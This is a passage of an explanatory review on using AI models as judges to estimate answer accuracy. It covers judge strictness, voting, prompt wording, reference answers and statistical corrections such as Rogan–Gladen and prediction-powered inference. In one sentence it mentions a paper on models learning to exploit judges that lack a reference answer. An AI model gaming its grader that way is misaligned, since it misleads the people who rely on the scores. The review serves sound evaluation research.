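The difficulty of the problem affects how much a stronger judge helps. Zhou and colleagues measured a judge's strength by how often it solved the problems itself, and its judging by balanced accuracy. Over all problems, the two rose together almost in a straight line. The pattern changed when the team split the problems by the average share of attempts that their 15 models got right:

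- On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, strength made little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about 0.65. In the other subjects it stayed flat.
- On medium problems, solved 40% to 50% of the time, judging improved steadily with strength, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems, solved 80% to 90% of the time, judging improved steadily until the judge itself solved about 90% of them. Beyond that point, small gains in strength brought large gains in judging.

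A balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that the judge accepts correct answers only 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy can be largest on hard questions, where actual accuracy is low, and on those questions the strongest judges in the study did hardly better than middling ones.

"Hard" is relative to the 15 models, most of which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Current models solve many of the problems that were hard for those models, so strength may help a new judge on them. The finding is more likely to hold for whichever problems are hard for the models of the time.

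The team also discarded the answers that judges rejected and measured how much the share of correct answers rose. On the hardest and easiest problems, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and both judges raised the share by 10 points or less.

Mathematical proofs show a similar pattern. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected repeated verdicts from each judge on each proof. To compare the judges at equal strictness, they set the number of negative votes needed for rejection so that each judge rejected at most 10% of the correct proofs. On the competition problems of Putnam100, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 55% of the wrong proofs and gpt-5-mini only 25%. On research-level problems, both accepted about 51%. With a limit of 5%, gpt-5-mini was still better on the research problems, but by much less than on the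 competition problems.

### A race between judges and answer models

Answer models improve too, and stronger ones make mistakes that are harder to catch. As a result, in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, filtering answers with GPT-4o as the judge brought a weaker model's accuracy close to a stronger model's. Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma 2 27B before GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong, and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards.

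If judges and answer models improve at the same pace, judges may never get better at grading the newest models' answers. The figures in the next table are invented. The old judge has a d′ of 1.5 on the old model's answers. The new judge has a d′ of 2.0 on those same answers, but only 1.5 on the new model's answers, because the new model's errors are subtler. Every judge accepts 90% of correct answers.

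| Judge | Answer model | Actual accuracy | False acceptance rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30% | 41% | +26 |
| New | Old | 30% | 24% | +14 |
| New | New | 60% | 41% | +11 |
| New | New, on a harder test | 30% | 41% | +26 |

The gap in the third row is less than half the gap in the first, but the judge still accepts 41% of wrong answers. The gap is smaller only because the new model gives fewer wrong answers. When researchers switch to a harder test, as they tend to do once models score well, the gap returns to its old size.

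Something like this may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam. In the dialogue study by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance rates for GPT-5.5's first answers give a d′ of 0.96, close to o3's 0.92, although both the judge and the answer model were about a year newer. The comparison is loose because the two tests had different formats, but it shows no sign that judges on this exam have improved faster than the models they grade.

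The gap is probably hardest to close when one developer supplies both the judge and the model it grades. Lu and colleagues found that models better at answering questions accepted a larger share of incorrect answers from themselves and sibling models.

### Better judges with larger gaps

When judges grade the same answers, differences between their results can't come from the model that wrote the answers. In the image-question test by Cai and colleagues, 14 judges, including several from 2026, all graded the same answers from GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows results for eight of these judges when the answers came without explanations, with d′ and the gap calculated from the published rates.

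| Judge | Questions it answered correctly itself | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 94% | 59% | 1.31 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 91% | 39% | 1.60 | +16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 91% | 65% | 0.94 | +30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52% | 93% | 82% | 0.54 | +41 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 49% | 39% | 33% | 0.16 | −11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47% | 77% | 72% | 0.17 | +28 |
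| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 67% | 59% | 0.19 | +16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 54% | 45% | 0.23 | +2 |

Gemma 3 4B answered the fewest questions correctly of the 14 models and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but it had the smallest gap between predicted and actual accuracy. It often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Gemini 3 Flash was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones but overestimated accuracy by 29 points.

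Among the 14 judges, those that answered more of the questions correctly also discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers (correlation 0.81). Their gaps were, if anything, larger (correlation 0.38), though with so few judges that could be chance. The six commercial judges had an average d′ of 0.91 and an average gap of 28 points, compared with 0.39 and 14 points for the eight open ones. The open judges wrongly rejected about 32% of correct answers, compared with 11% for the commercial judges, which lowered the accuracy they predicted and brought it closer to the actual accuracy.

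Newer models were not always better judges either. GPT-5.6 Luna discriminated much worse than the older GPT-5.4, though it also answered fewer of the questions correctly. Each d′ has a margin of error of around 0.4, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the best and worst judges is much larger than this margin.

The newest judges did better in other studies. In the solar-cell study described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the accuracy far more closely than the much smaller Qwen3-8B did, though we can't tell from two totals how well either judge separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On computer-use tasks, the strongest judges' errors were less skewed towards leniency, and Sun and colleagues found that the top judges were close to balanced between leniency and harshness.

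### Bias, strictness and capability

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined whether other faults of AI judges shrink as the judges become more capable. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. In most of the tests, the judge had to pick the better of two answers.

Stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers switched order, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding to an answer swayed the smallest Qwen3 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time.

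In one study, upgrading the judge rarely made it clearly more accurate. Of 18 tests of whether one model was more accurate than the next one down, only two showed a clear difference after correction for the number of tests, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. No new MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. In the task closest to predicting accuracy, the judges graded 200 technical answers one at a time. The smallest Qwen3 matched the human label 59.5% of the time and the largest 53.0%, a difference that could be chance. The study doesn't report whether the judges accepted too many answers, so it supports caution about upgrades more than any claim about the gap between predicted and actual accuracy.

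Zhu and colleagues conclude from their five judges that a judge's strictness does not track its capability. On the general conversations of MT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash gave the best answers by the panel's average score and was also the most lenient judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost as well but were the strictest judges. But on the mental-health conversations of MindEval, Gemini gave lower scores than the panel average.

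The published scores only partly support the claim that a judge's capability and strictness are unrelated. The two were unrelated on one test but closely related on MindEval, where the three strongest answer models were also the three strictest judges, in the same order: Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. With only five judges, neither pattern is reliable.

Capability showed more clearly in how far apart a judge scored the answer models. On MT-Bench, the highest and lowest average scores that Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 each gave differed by 2.6 to 2.7 points, compared with 0.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A wide spread doesn't prove good judgment, especially since the ranking of the answer models comes from these same judges. But it fits the results on image questions, where more capable judges discriminated better but didn't have smaller gaps.

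### Models that write checking programs

The most recent models appear in a related test where the usual error is in the opposite direction. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as changing a customer's booking or fixing a software fault. The test covered 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases, some valid solutions and some not. Unlike an ordinary judge, the model must set its rules before it sees the solutions.

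Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The table shows four OpenAI models. Its last column gives the gap if half of the solutions were valid, counting a missing verdict on an invalid solution as an acceptance.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
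| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 87% | −26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 85% | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 96% | −20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 95% | −14 |

Here newer models are clearly better at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for the two rose at every step, from 22 points for GPT-5.1 to 62 for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19. The gap shrank less steadily. It widened from −12 to −20 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite better discrimination, because the newer model's programs were stricter.

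Much of this strictness came from faulty programs. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program whose list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the program rejected them all. A judge that read each solution could have noticed that the query was harmless, which is one reason not to expect the same strictness when these models grade answers directly.

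The researchers also tested whether GPT-6 Astra wrote better programs when it reasoned for longer. With the standard agent software, more reasoning raised the acceptance rate for valid solutions by 2.8 points but lowered the rejection rate for invalid ones by 2.3, so the change was almost entirely an increase in leniency. On tasks that checked an agent's use of tools, the programs written with more reasoning accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and they rejected only three invalid solutions that had been accepted before.

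## What reduces over-optimism when there is no answer key?

Making a judge stricter reduces over-optimism and can remove nearly all of it on a given test. But the judge then rejects most of the correct answers too, and its score is about right only for models of a certain accuracy. Most remedies researchers have tried, including repeated checks and unanimous votes, work mainly by making the judge stricter. Giving the judge new information, such as a source document, can also help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

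### How the UQ validators work

Nie and colleagues designed their validators to put precision ahead of finding every correct answer. They built them from three kinds of check, each a separate prompt:

- *Cycle consistency.* The judge reads the answer, infers what question it must have been answering, and compares that with the real question. If a question asks for the value of a limit and the answer only proves that the limit exists, the two questions will differ.
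- *Fact and logic check.* The judge looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors in the answer.
- *Correctness.* The judge decides whether the answer is accurate and complete. This is the detailed prompt discussed earlier.

A wrong number that directly answers the question can easily pass the first check, so the other two have to catch it.

The team then repeated the checks in two ways. In repeated sampling, the judge starts from scratch each time. In iterated reflection, it reconsiders its previous verdict. A majority vote accepts an answer if most verdicts are positive, and a unanimous vote accepts it only if all are.

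The default validator combines these parts in a pipeline. An answer goes through three cycle-consistency checks, then three fact and logic checks, then three correctness checks. It moves to the next stage only if all three verdicts are positive, so it needs nine approvals to pass. The strictest version accepts an answer only if it passes the full pipeline with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Did the pipeline remove the gap?

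Nie and colleagues report that the o3 pipeline "largely removes over-optimism across all models". The published rates for the 500 exam answers support this for the overall score. They match counts of 71 accepted answers and 64 correct by the key, both out of 496 (a few verdicts were presumably missing), which give a predicted accuracy of 14.3% and an actual accuracy of 12.9%.

But only 22 of the 71 accepted answers were correct. The pipeline also rejected 42 correct answers, which almost cancelled out the 49 it wrongly accepted. The table gives counts for this and other methods, calculated in the same way from the published rates.

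| Method | Answers accepted | Correct among them | Gap (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | +36 | 0.92 |
| o3, three correctness checks, majority | 156 | 42 | +18 | 1.01 |
| o3, three correctness checks, unanimous | 55 | 16 | −2 | 0.66 |
| o3, pipeline | 71 | 22 | +1 | 0.81 |
| o3, longer pipeline | 61 | 16 | 0 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, pipeline | 385 | 61 | +64 | 0.88 |
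| Five models, majority | 328 | 59 | +53 | 1.03 |
| Five models, unanimous | 84 | 21 | +4 | 0.60 |
| Three models, debate | 93 | 23 | +6 | 0.62 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines | 40 | 16 | −5 | 0.91 |

The pipeline did little to reduce over-optimism in o3-mini, which still accepted 385 of the 500 answers after all nine checks. The pipeline's success in removing the gap for o3 therefore depended on the model as well as the procedure. Similarly, a majority vote of five models left a gap of 53 points because the five included lenient judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Requiring all five to agree reduced the gap to 4 points.

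The two-model pipeline had the highest precision, at 40%, but it was too strict, accepting only 8% of the answers when 13% were correct. Its accuracy of 85.4% was the best of any method, but below the 87% that rejecting every answer would achieve.

The o3 pipeline's small gap is also partly due to the difficulty of the exam. The pipeline accepted 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. At these rates, predicted accuracy equals actual accuracy for a model that is right about 15% of the time, which happens to be close to the average for this exam. A model that is right half the time would get a predicted accuracy of 23%, which is 27 points too low. The pipeline would probably accept a larger share of correct answers on an easier test, but its acceptance rates would have to be measured again before anyone could rely on its score there.

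The pipeline also showed little of the earlier favouritism towards OpenAI's models, but any favouritism would be harder to see in a judge that rejects six answers in seven than in one that accepts half.

### Better judgment or more strictness?

The pipeline's d′, which doesn't depend on strictness, was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for o3 with the plain prompt. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.35, so the pipeline may be slightly better or worse than the plain prompt, but nothing suggests a large improvement.

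If o3 had kept the discrimination it showed with the plain prompt and only become stricter, accepting 11% of the wrong answers as the pipeline did, it would have accepted about 25 of the 64 correct answers. The pipeline, with its nine checks, accepted 22.

Extra strictness is still useful for screening. An expert who read all 500 answers would find one correct answer for every 7.7 read. That number falls to 4.8 if the expert reads only the answers o3 accepted with the plain prompt, to 3.2 with the o3 pipeline, and to 2.5 with the two-model version. However, experts would never see about two-thirds of the correct answers with the o3 pipeline, or about three-quarters with the two-model version. Repeated checks are also a practical way to make a judge stricter, because a plain prompt gives only a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

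Nie and colleagues warn that this control is unreliable. When they lengthened the o3 pipeline, both its precision and its true acceptance rate fell. But the longer version accepted only six fewer correct answers and four fewer wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Correlated errors also weakened the repeated checks. A single correctness check by o3 accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. Three checks all accepted 9% of the wrong answers, compared with the 2% or so expected if their errors were independent.

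The evidence for iterated reflection is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision to 23%, compared with 16% for five separate checks with a unanimous vote. However, the published rates for the five rounds of reflection match a sample of 81 answers, 16 of them correct, not the full 500. About 20% of those 81 answers were correct, compared with 13% of the full set, so even a judge that accepted answers at random would have had higher precision on the smaller sample. Reflection did make Claude stricter, but Claude distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than with separate checks (d′ of about 0.25, compared with 0.5).

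### Letting a minority reject an answer

Evaluators can also make a group of judges stricter without requiring all of them to agree. In their study of feedback on student programs, Jain and colleagues proposed a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of 14 judges call it invalid. This suits judges that rarely object, because their objections are more informative than their approvals.

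The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. For the six models whose comments experts had labelled, the accuracy it predicted was off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

Missing verdicts also affected the veto less. Before the researchers repaired the data, about a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points. The majority vote required eight positive verdicts to accept a comment, so every missing verdict counted against the comment. The veto counts only objections, and repairing the data hardly changed its results.

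Even so, the veto accepted 69% of the invalid comments. Its predicted accuracies were close to the actual ones because more than nine in ten comments were valid. At these acceptance rates, predicted and actual accuracy match for a model if 94% of its comments are valid. If only half were valid, the veto would overrate the model by about 32 points. Jain and colleagues chose a limit of four votes because it worked best on their labelled comments, and they acknowledge that the method therefore needs some expert labels. A different task would probably need a different limit.

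### Why adding jurors often helps little

Shared errors limit how much extra votes can help. Yang and colleagues measured this limit on LLMBar's misleading answer pairs by sampling several verdicts from the same model and taking the majority.

Errors in a Qwen3 model's repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula given earlier, five such verdicts are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. For the MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.66 to 0.71, so five verdicts are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

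Extra votes barely changed the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model, which was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This isn't a good test of whether voting helps, because the judge was wrong more than half the time, so a majority of five independent votes would have been less accurate than one. LLMBar provides a better test, of how well assuming independent errors predicts the accuracy of juries in general. Predictions based on that assumption were typically off by 7.8 points, while those that allowed for the measured correlation were off by 0.8.

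Mixing models from different developers is an obvious way to make their errors less alike, and judges do tend to be better at catching mistakes from outside their own model family. But the mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their models' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that people who use juries should report both the number of jurors and how strongly their errors correlate.

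Votes on images gave similar results. In *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 models judged charts that other models had produced as code. In one task, the judge saw an original chart and an attempted copy, and had to accept or reject the copy. In another, it had to decide whether a model had edited a chart as requested without changing anything else. Experts had labelled each result, about half of them as acceptable.

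Taking the majority of up to nine verdicts moderately improved GPT-5.2's accuracy on edited charts and Gemini 3 Pro's on copied ones. Most of the open models improved little or got slightly worse.

Debate between judges can change many more verdicts. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model was almost 32 points more accurate after debating the much stronger GLM-5.1 than in its first round. Much of this gain may come from the weaker model giving way to the stronger one, and a user could get that more cheaply by asking only the stronger model. Yang and colleagues also caution that their software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first answer and did not keep the original responses. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from replacing these default votes with readable verdicts. In the UQ experiment, a debate among three models accepted 93 answers, 23 of them correct,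 which is no better than a unanimous vote of five.

### Changing the instructions

A small change in a judge's instructions can greatly affect how strict it is. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), a paper about how models learn to exploit judges that have no reference answer, tested this on programming problems. Each problem had 16 candidate programs, and unit tests established which ones worked. The researchers gave some of the judges a strict and a lenient version of the prompt, whose framing differed by one word.

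The paper's measure of inflation is positive when judges accept too much and negative when they reject too much. Between the strict prompt and the lenient one, it rose from −0.11 to +0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and from −0.09 to +0.16 for Ministral-3-8B. The programs were the same, so the change in wording alone made both judges go from too strict to too generous.

A user can therefore often remove a gap by adjusting the prompt, but can't know which wording is right without some trusted labels. Strict wording doesn't always suffice either. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B still had inflation of 0.52 and 0.38 with the strict prompt. In the chart study, the prompts called the judge a "strict" specialist and told it to reject any copy with visible defects. Gemini 3 Pro still accepted 42% of the flawed copies and 94% of the good ones, a gap of about +18 points. GPT-5.2 was too strict on copies (a gap of about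 −9 points) but too lenient on edits (about +11).

Another common instruction is to solve the problem before judging the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that this reduced inflation only for judges able to solve the task. The instruction made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, worse. Among the larger Qwen3 judges, the benefit levelled off at 8 billion parameters.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple theory that would explain this. It assumes that a judge without a reference always uses the solve-and-match strategy described earlier. Asking the judge to write out its solution can make it compare more carefully, but the comparison is only as reliable as the solution. The theory applies to questions with a single answer and doesn't cover judges with outside evidence or detailed marking criteria. The earlier prime-number example also shows that judges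 miss some errors they would not have made themselves.

Including worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) has had mixed results. In the comparison of 60 judge designs, the medium-length prompt, which included four examples, had a slightly smaller gap than the shortest one. But those judges had the answer key, so there was little over-optimism to remove. The medium-length prompt also added instructions, so the effect of the examples alone is unclear.

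Training a model to be a critic can make the problem worse. On edited charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 48.7% of the results, exactly the share that was acceptable, though it could barely tell good edits from bad. LLaVA-Critic-R1, the same model with further training in evaluation, accepted 72.2%. It accepted more good edits but also far more bad ones, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 58% to 55%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar increase in leniency after reinforcement learning in another family of models, MiMo-VL, when the models answered without reasoning first.

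### Supplying the missing information

If a correct answer exists, giving it to the judge usually works far better than any of these methods. Han and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers about solar-cell research with and without an answer key. The actual accuracy of the answers was 20.4%.

| Judge | Key supplied? | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Predicted accuracy | Gap (points) |
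|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 31% | 11% | 23.0% | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 2% | 0.1% | 20.1% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 41% | 46% | 48.4% | +28 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 17% | 10% | 25.2% | +5 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 22% | 58% | 62.1% | +42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 7% | 17% | 32.5% | +12 |

With the key, all three judges accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which a stricter threshold can't do. The table also shows that Claude Opus 5.5's gap without the key was small partly because it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, which offset most of the wrong ones it accepted.

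Many real questions have no reference answer, but a document may settle them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*'s test on 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers, giving the judge a passage of background knowledge raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852, compared with 0.919 when it had the reference answer.

Without help, the judge in this test was too strict. It rejected 54% of the correct answers and accepted only about 17% of the wrong ones, so it would have estimated accuracy at about 32% instead of 50%. Giving it the background passage nearly eliminated this gap, and giving it the reference answer left a gap of about +4 points. Extra information can therefore correct errors in either direction.

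Oddly, the judge did better when it saw the answer without the question, rejecting only 20% of correct answers. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use that as the key. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

Giving judges the relevant document mattered more than using a better judge. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but was less accurate without the document than Gemini 2.5 Flash was with it.

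The judge may not need the whole document. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. When the judge saw the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

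### When several answers are acceptable

A reference answer is much less useful when it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had the judge find the sentences with factual errors in news summaries. It gave the judge the original article, a summary written by a person, both or neither.

| Judge also saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
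| Neither | 0.565 | 80% |
| Human summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and human summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The human summary did not help by itself, and giving the judge both the summary and the article removed most of the benefit of the article alone. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts. The judge seems to have treated a sentence as unsupported if the human summary left it out, even when the article confirmed it. Supplying this kind of reference may make an over-optimistic judge far too strict.

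Short factual answers can have the same problem if the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In a test from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges that relied on references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers, mostly for this reason, and wrongly accepted 5. The predicted accuracy was therefore about 10 points too low.

The paper also examined 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but factually correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. This suggests that a judge can accept an answer that matches the reference, but should check independent facts before rejecting one that doesn't.

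A reference also helps less if the judge can't detect how the answer differs from it. The judges of copied charts were given the original, and LLaVA-Critic-R1 still accepted 91% of the flawed copies.

### Judges that overrule the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that some judge models ignored the wrong references much more than others did. A judge that followed a wrong reference would have accepted answers that matched it and rejected answers that matched the original.

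On a set of science questions with the original references, GPT-4o followed the instructions in 98.5% of cases. When the researchers replaced these references with random answers of the same type, this fell to 49.8%. Its most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. When the wrong references were more plausible, GPT-4o followed the instructions in 77.1% of cases. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random references. Reasoning before answering may explain part of the difference, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reached 85.2% in the same test and the ordinary version 49.3%.

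Prompting did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. The next table shows how many points of accuracy it lost on the science questions when the reference was wrong.

| Prompt | Loss with random references (points) | Loss with plausible references (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| More direct instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |

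Direct instructions helped somewhat, but worked examples did not. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o follow plausible references more often but random ones less often, apparently because reasoning gave it more chance to rely on what it had learned in training.

This test is deliberately artificial, and a judge trying to find the truth would often do better to overrule a wrong key. Over-optimism is a greater concern when a correct reference contradicts a judge's mistaken belief. The researchers also looked at questions that the judges themselves had answered wrongly. On these, judges followed the reference almost equally accurately whether it was the correct answer or their own wrong one. Judges therefore seem to follow a correct key in most such cases, perhaps because their mistaken beliefs tend to be weaker than their correct ones.

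## How can a small labelled sample correct the score?

When no answer key exists, evaluators can still correct a judge's score, without changing any verdict, by using a calibration sample of a few hundred answers labelled by experts. The oldest method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, takes the formula for predicted accuracy and solves it for the actual accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (predicted accuracy − F) / (T − F)

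Suppose a judge gives a model a score of 37.8%, and the labelled sample shows that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is always wrong would still score 30%, so only the other 7.8 points reflect correct answers. Each point of actual accuracy adds 0.6 points to the score, because T − F is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The corrected accuracy is therefore 7.8 / 0.6, or 13%.

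The result depends heavily on F. The table keeps the reported 37.8% and the true acceptance rate of 90%, and changes only the estimate of F.

| Estimate of F | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 19.7% |
| 28% | 15.8% |
| 30% | 13.0% |
| 32% | 10.0% |
| 35% | 5.1% |
| 40% | −4.4% |

An error in T matters much less here, because the model gives few correct answers. If T were 85%, the result would be 14.2%. Errors in T matter more for a model that is nearly always right.

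The correction becomes unreliable as T − F approaches zero. On the very hard exam questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the plain prompt reported an accuracy of 89%, with a T of 90.8% and an F of 88.7%. Correcting with those rates gives the actual accuracy, 13%, but estimating F at 88% would have given 36%, and estimating it at 89% would have given zero. No realistic number of labels would be enough to measure F that precisely. If T and F are equal, the judge reports the same score for every model, whatever its actual accuracy, so no correction is possible.

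### The margin of error

A corrected score has two sources of chance error: the answers in the test and the answers in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues give an interval that counts both. Let *p* be the predicted accuracy on *n* judged answers, *a* the corrected accuracy, and *m₀* and *m₁* the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. Then

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + a² × T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

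The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

For the judge that reports 37.8%, 1,000 judged answers and a calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers give an interval from 0% to about 26%. Treating T and F as known exactly would narrow it to between about 8% and 18%. Uncertainty about F alone accounts for 86% of the variance.

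In simulations with samples of this size, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the actual accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the judge's errors cancel out.

When evaluators can choose which answers go into the calibration sample, they can narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever kind, wrong or correct, contributes more uncertainty. Under the paper's rule, the ratio of wrong to correct answers should be about (1/p − 1) × √(F / (1 − T)). In the example, this gives 148 wrong answers and 52 correct ones, and reduces the margin of error from about 14 points to 12.

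The paper also estimates that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points long when this judge's score is 30%. A score of 30% corresponds to an accuracy of zero, so much of the interval falls below zero and is cut off, which makes it unusually short for that number of labels.

Experts could also label 200 of the model's own answers, chosen at random, and ignore the judge's grades. They would find about 26 correct, an accuracy of 13% with a margin of error of 4.7 points. In this example, simple counting gives a more precise estimate from 200 labels than the correction does.

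Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally reliable on correct and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help. Just above that level, the correction helps only with models that are right about half the time. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

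### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the labelled answers to measure the judge's average error directly. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = predicted accuracy + average of (label − verdict)

Labels and verdicts count as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Suppose the judge's score is again 37.8%, and experts label a random 200 of the same model's answers. Of these, the experts find 26 correct, while the judge accepted 76. The average error is (26 − 76) / 200, or −25 points, and adding it to the judge's score gives a corrected estimate of 12.8%.

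Because this method does not divide by T − F, it doesn't break down when the judge is poor. It can still do worse than the labels alone, because a poor judge's verdicts mostly add noise. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = share correct among the labelled answers + λ × (predicted accuracy on the unlabelled answers − predicted accuracy on the labelled answers)

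Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives the plain formula. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.24 in the example.

The next table compares the methods for a model that is right 13% of the time, using labels on 200 randomly chosen answers of its own and 1,000 further answers that only the judge has graded.

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
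|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±11 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±7 |
| Labels alone | ±4.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, with large samples and labels from the same answer model, even the plain version always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version reaches the smallest variance that theory allows.

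The advantage disappears when the labels come from a different model. Suppose experts labelled answers from an older model that was right half the time. The judge would have given that model 60%, an average error of −10 points. Adding −10 to the new model's 37.8% gives 27.8%, more than twice its actual accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 13%, because T and F do not depend on how many answers are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and in their simulations it stays accurate when the calibration sample is easier or harder than the test. The correction requires the judge to have the same T and F on both.

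### Error rates borrowed from another model

That condition often fails in practice, and Fiedler's study of MMLU-Pro questions shows the consequences. The study treats Qwen 2.5 7B as an established model whose answers are already labelled, and Gemma 3 12B as a new model with no labelled answers. It uses a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when Mistral Large was the judge.

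| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Actual difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model, same total | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
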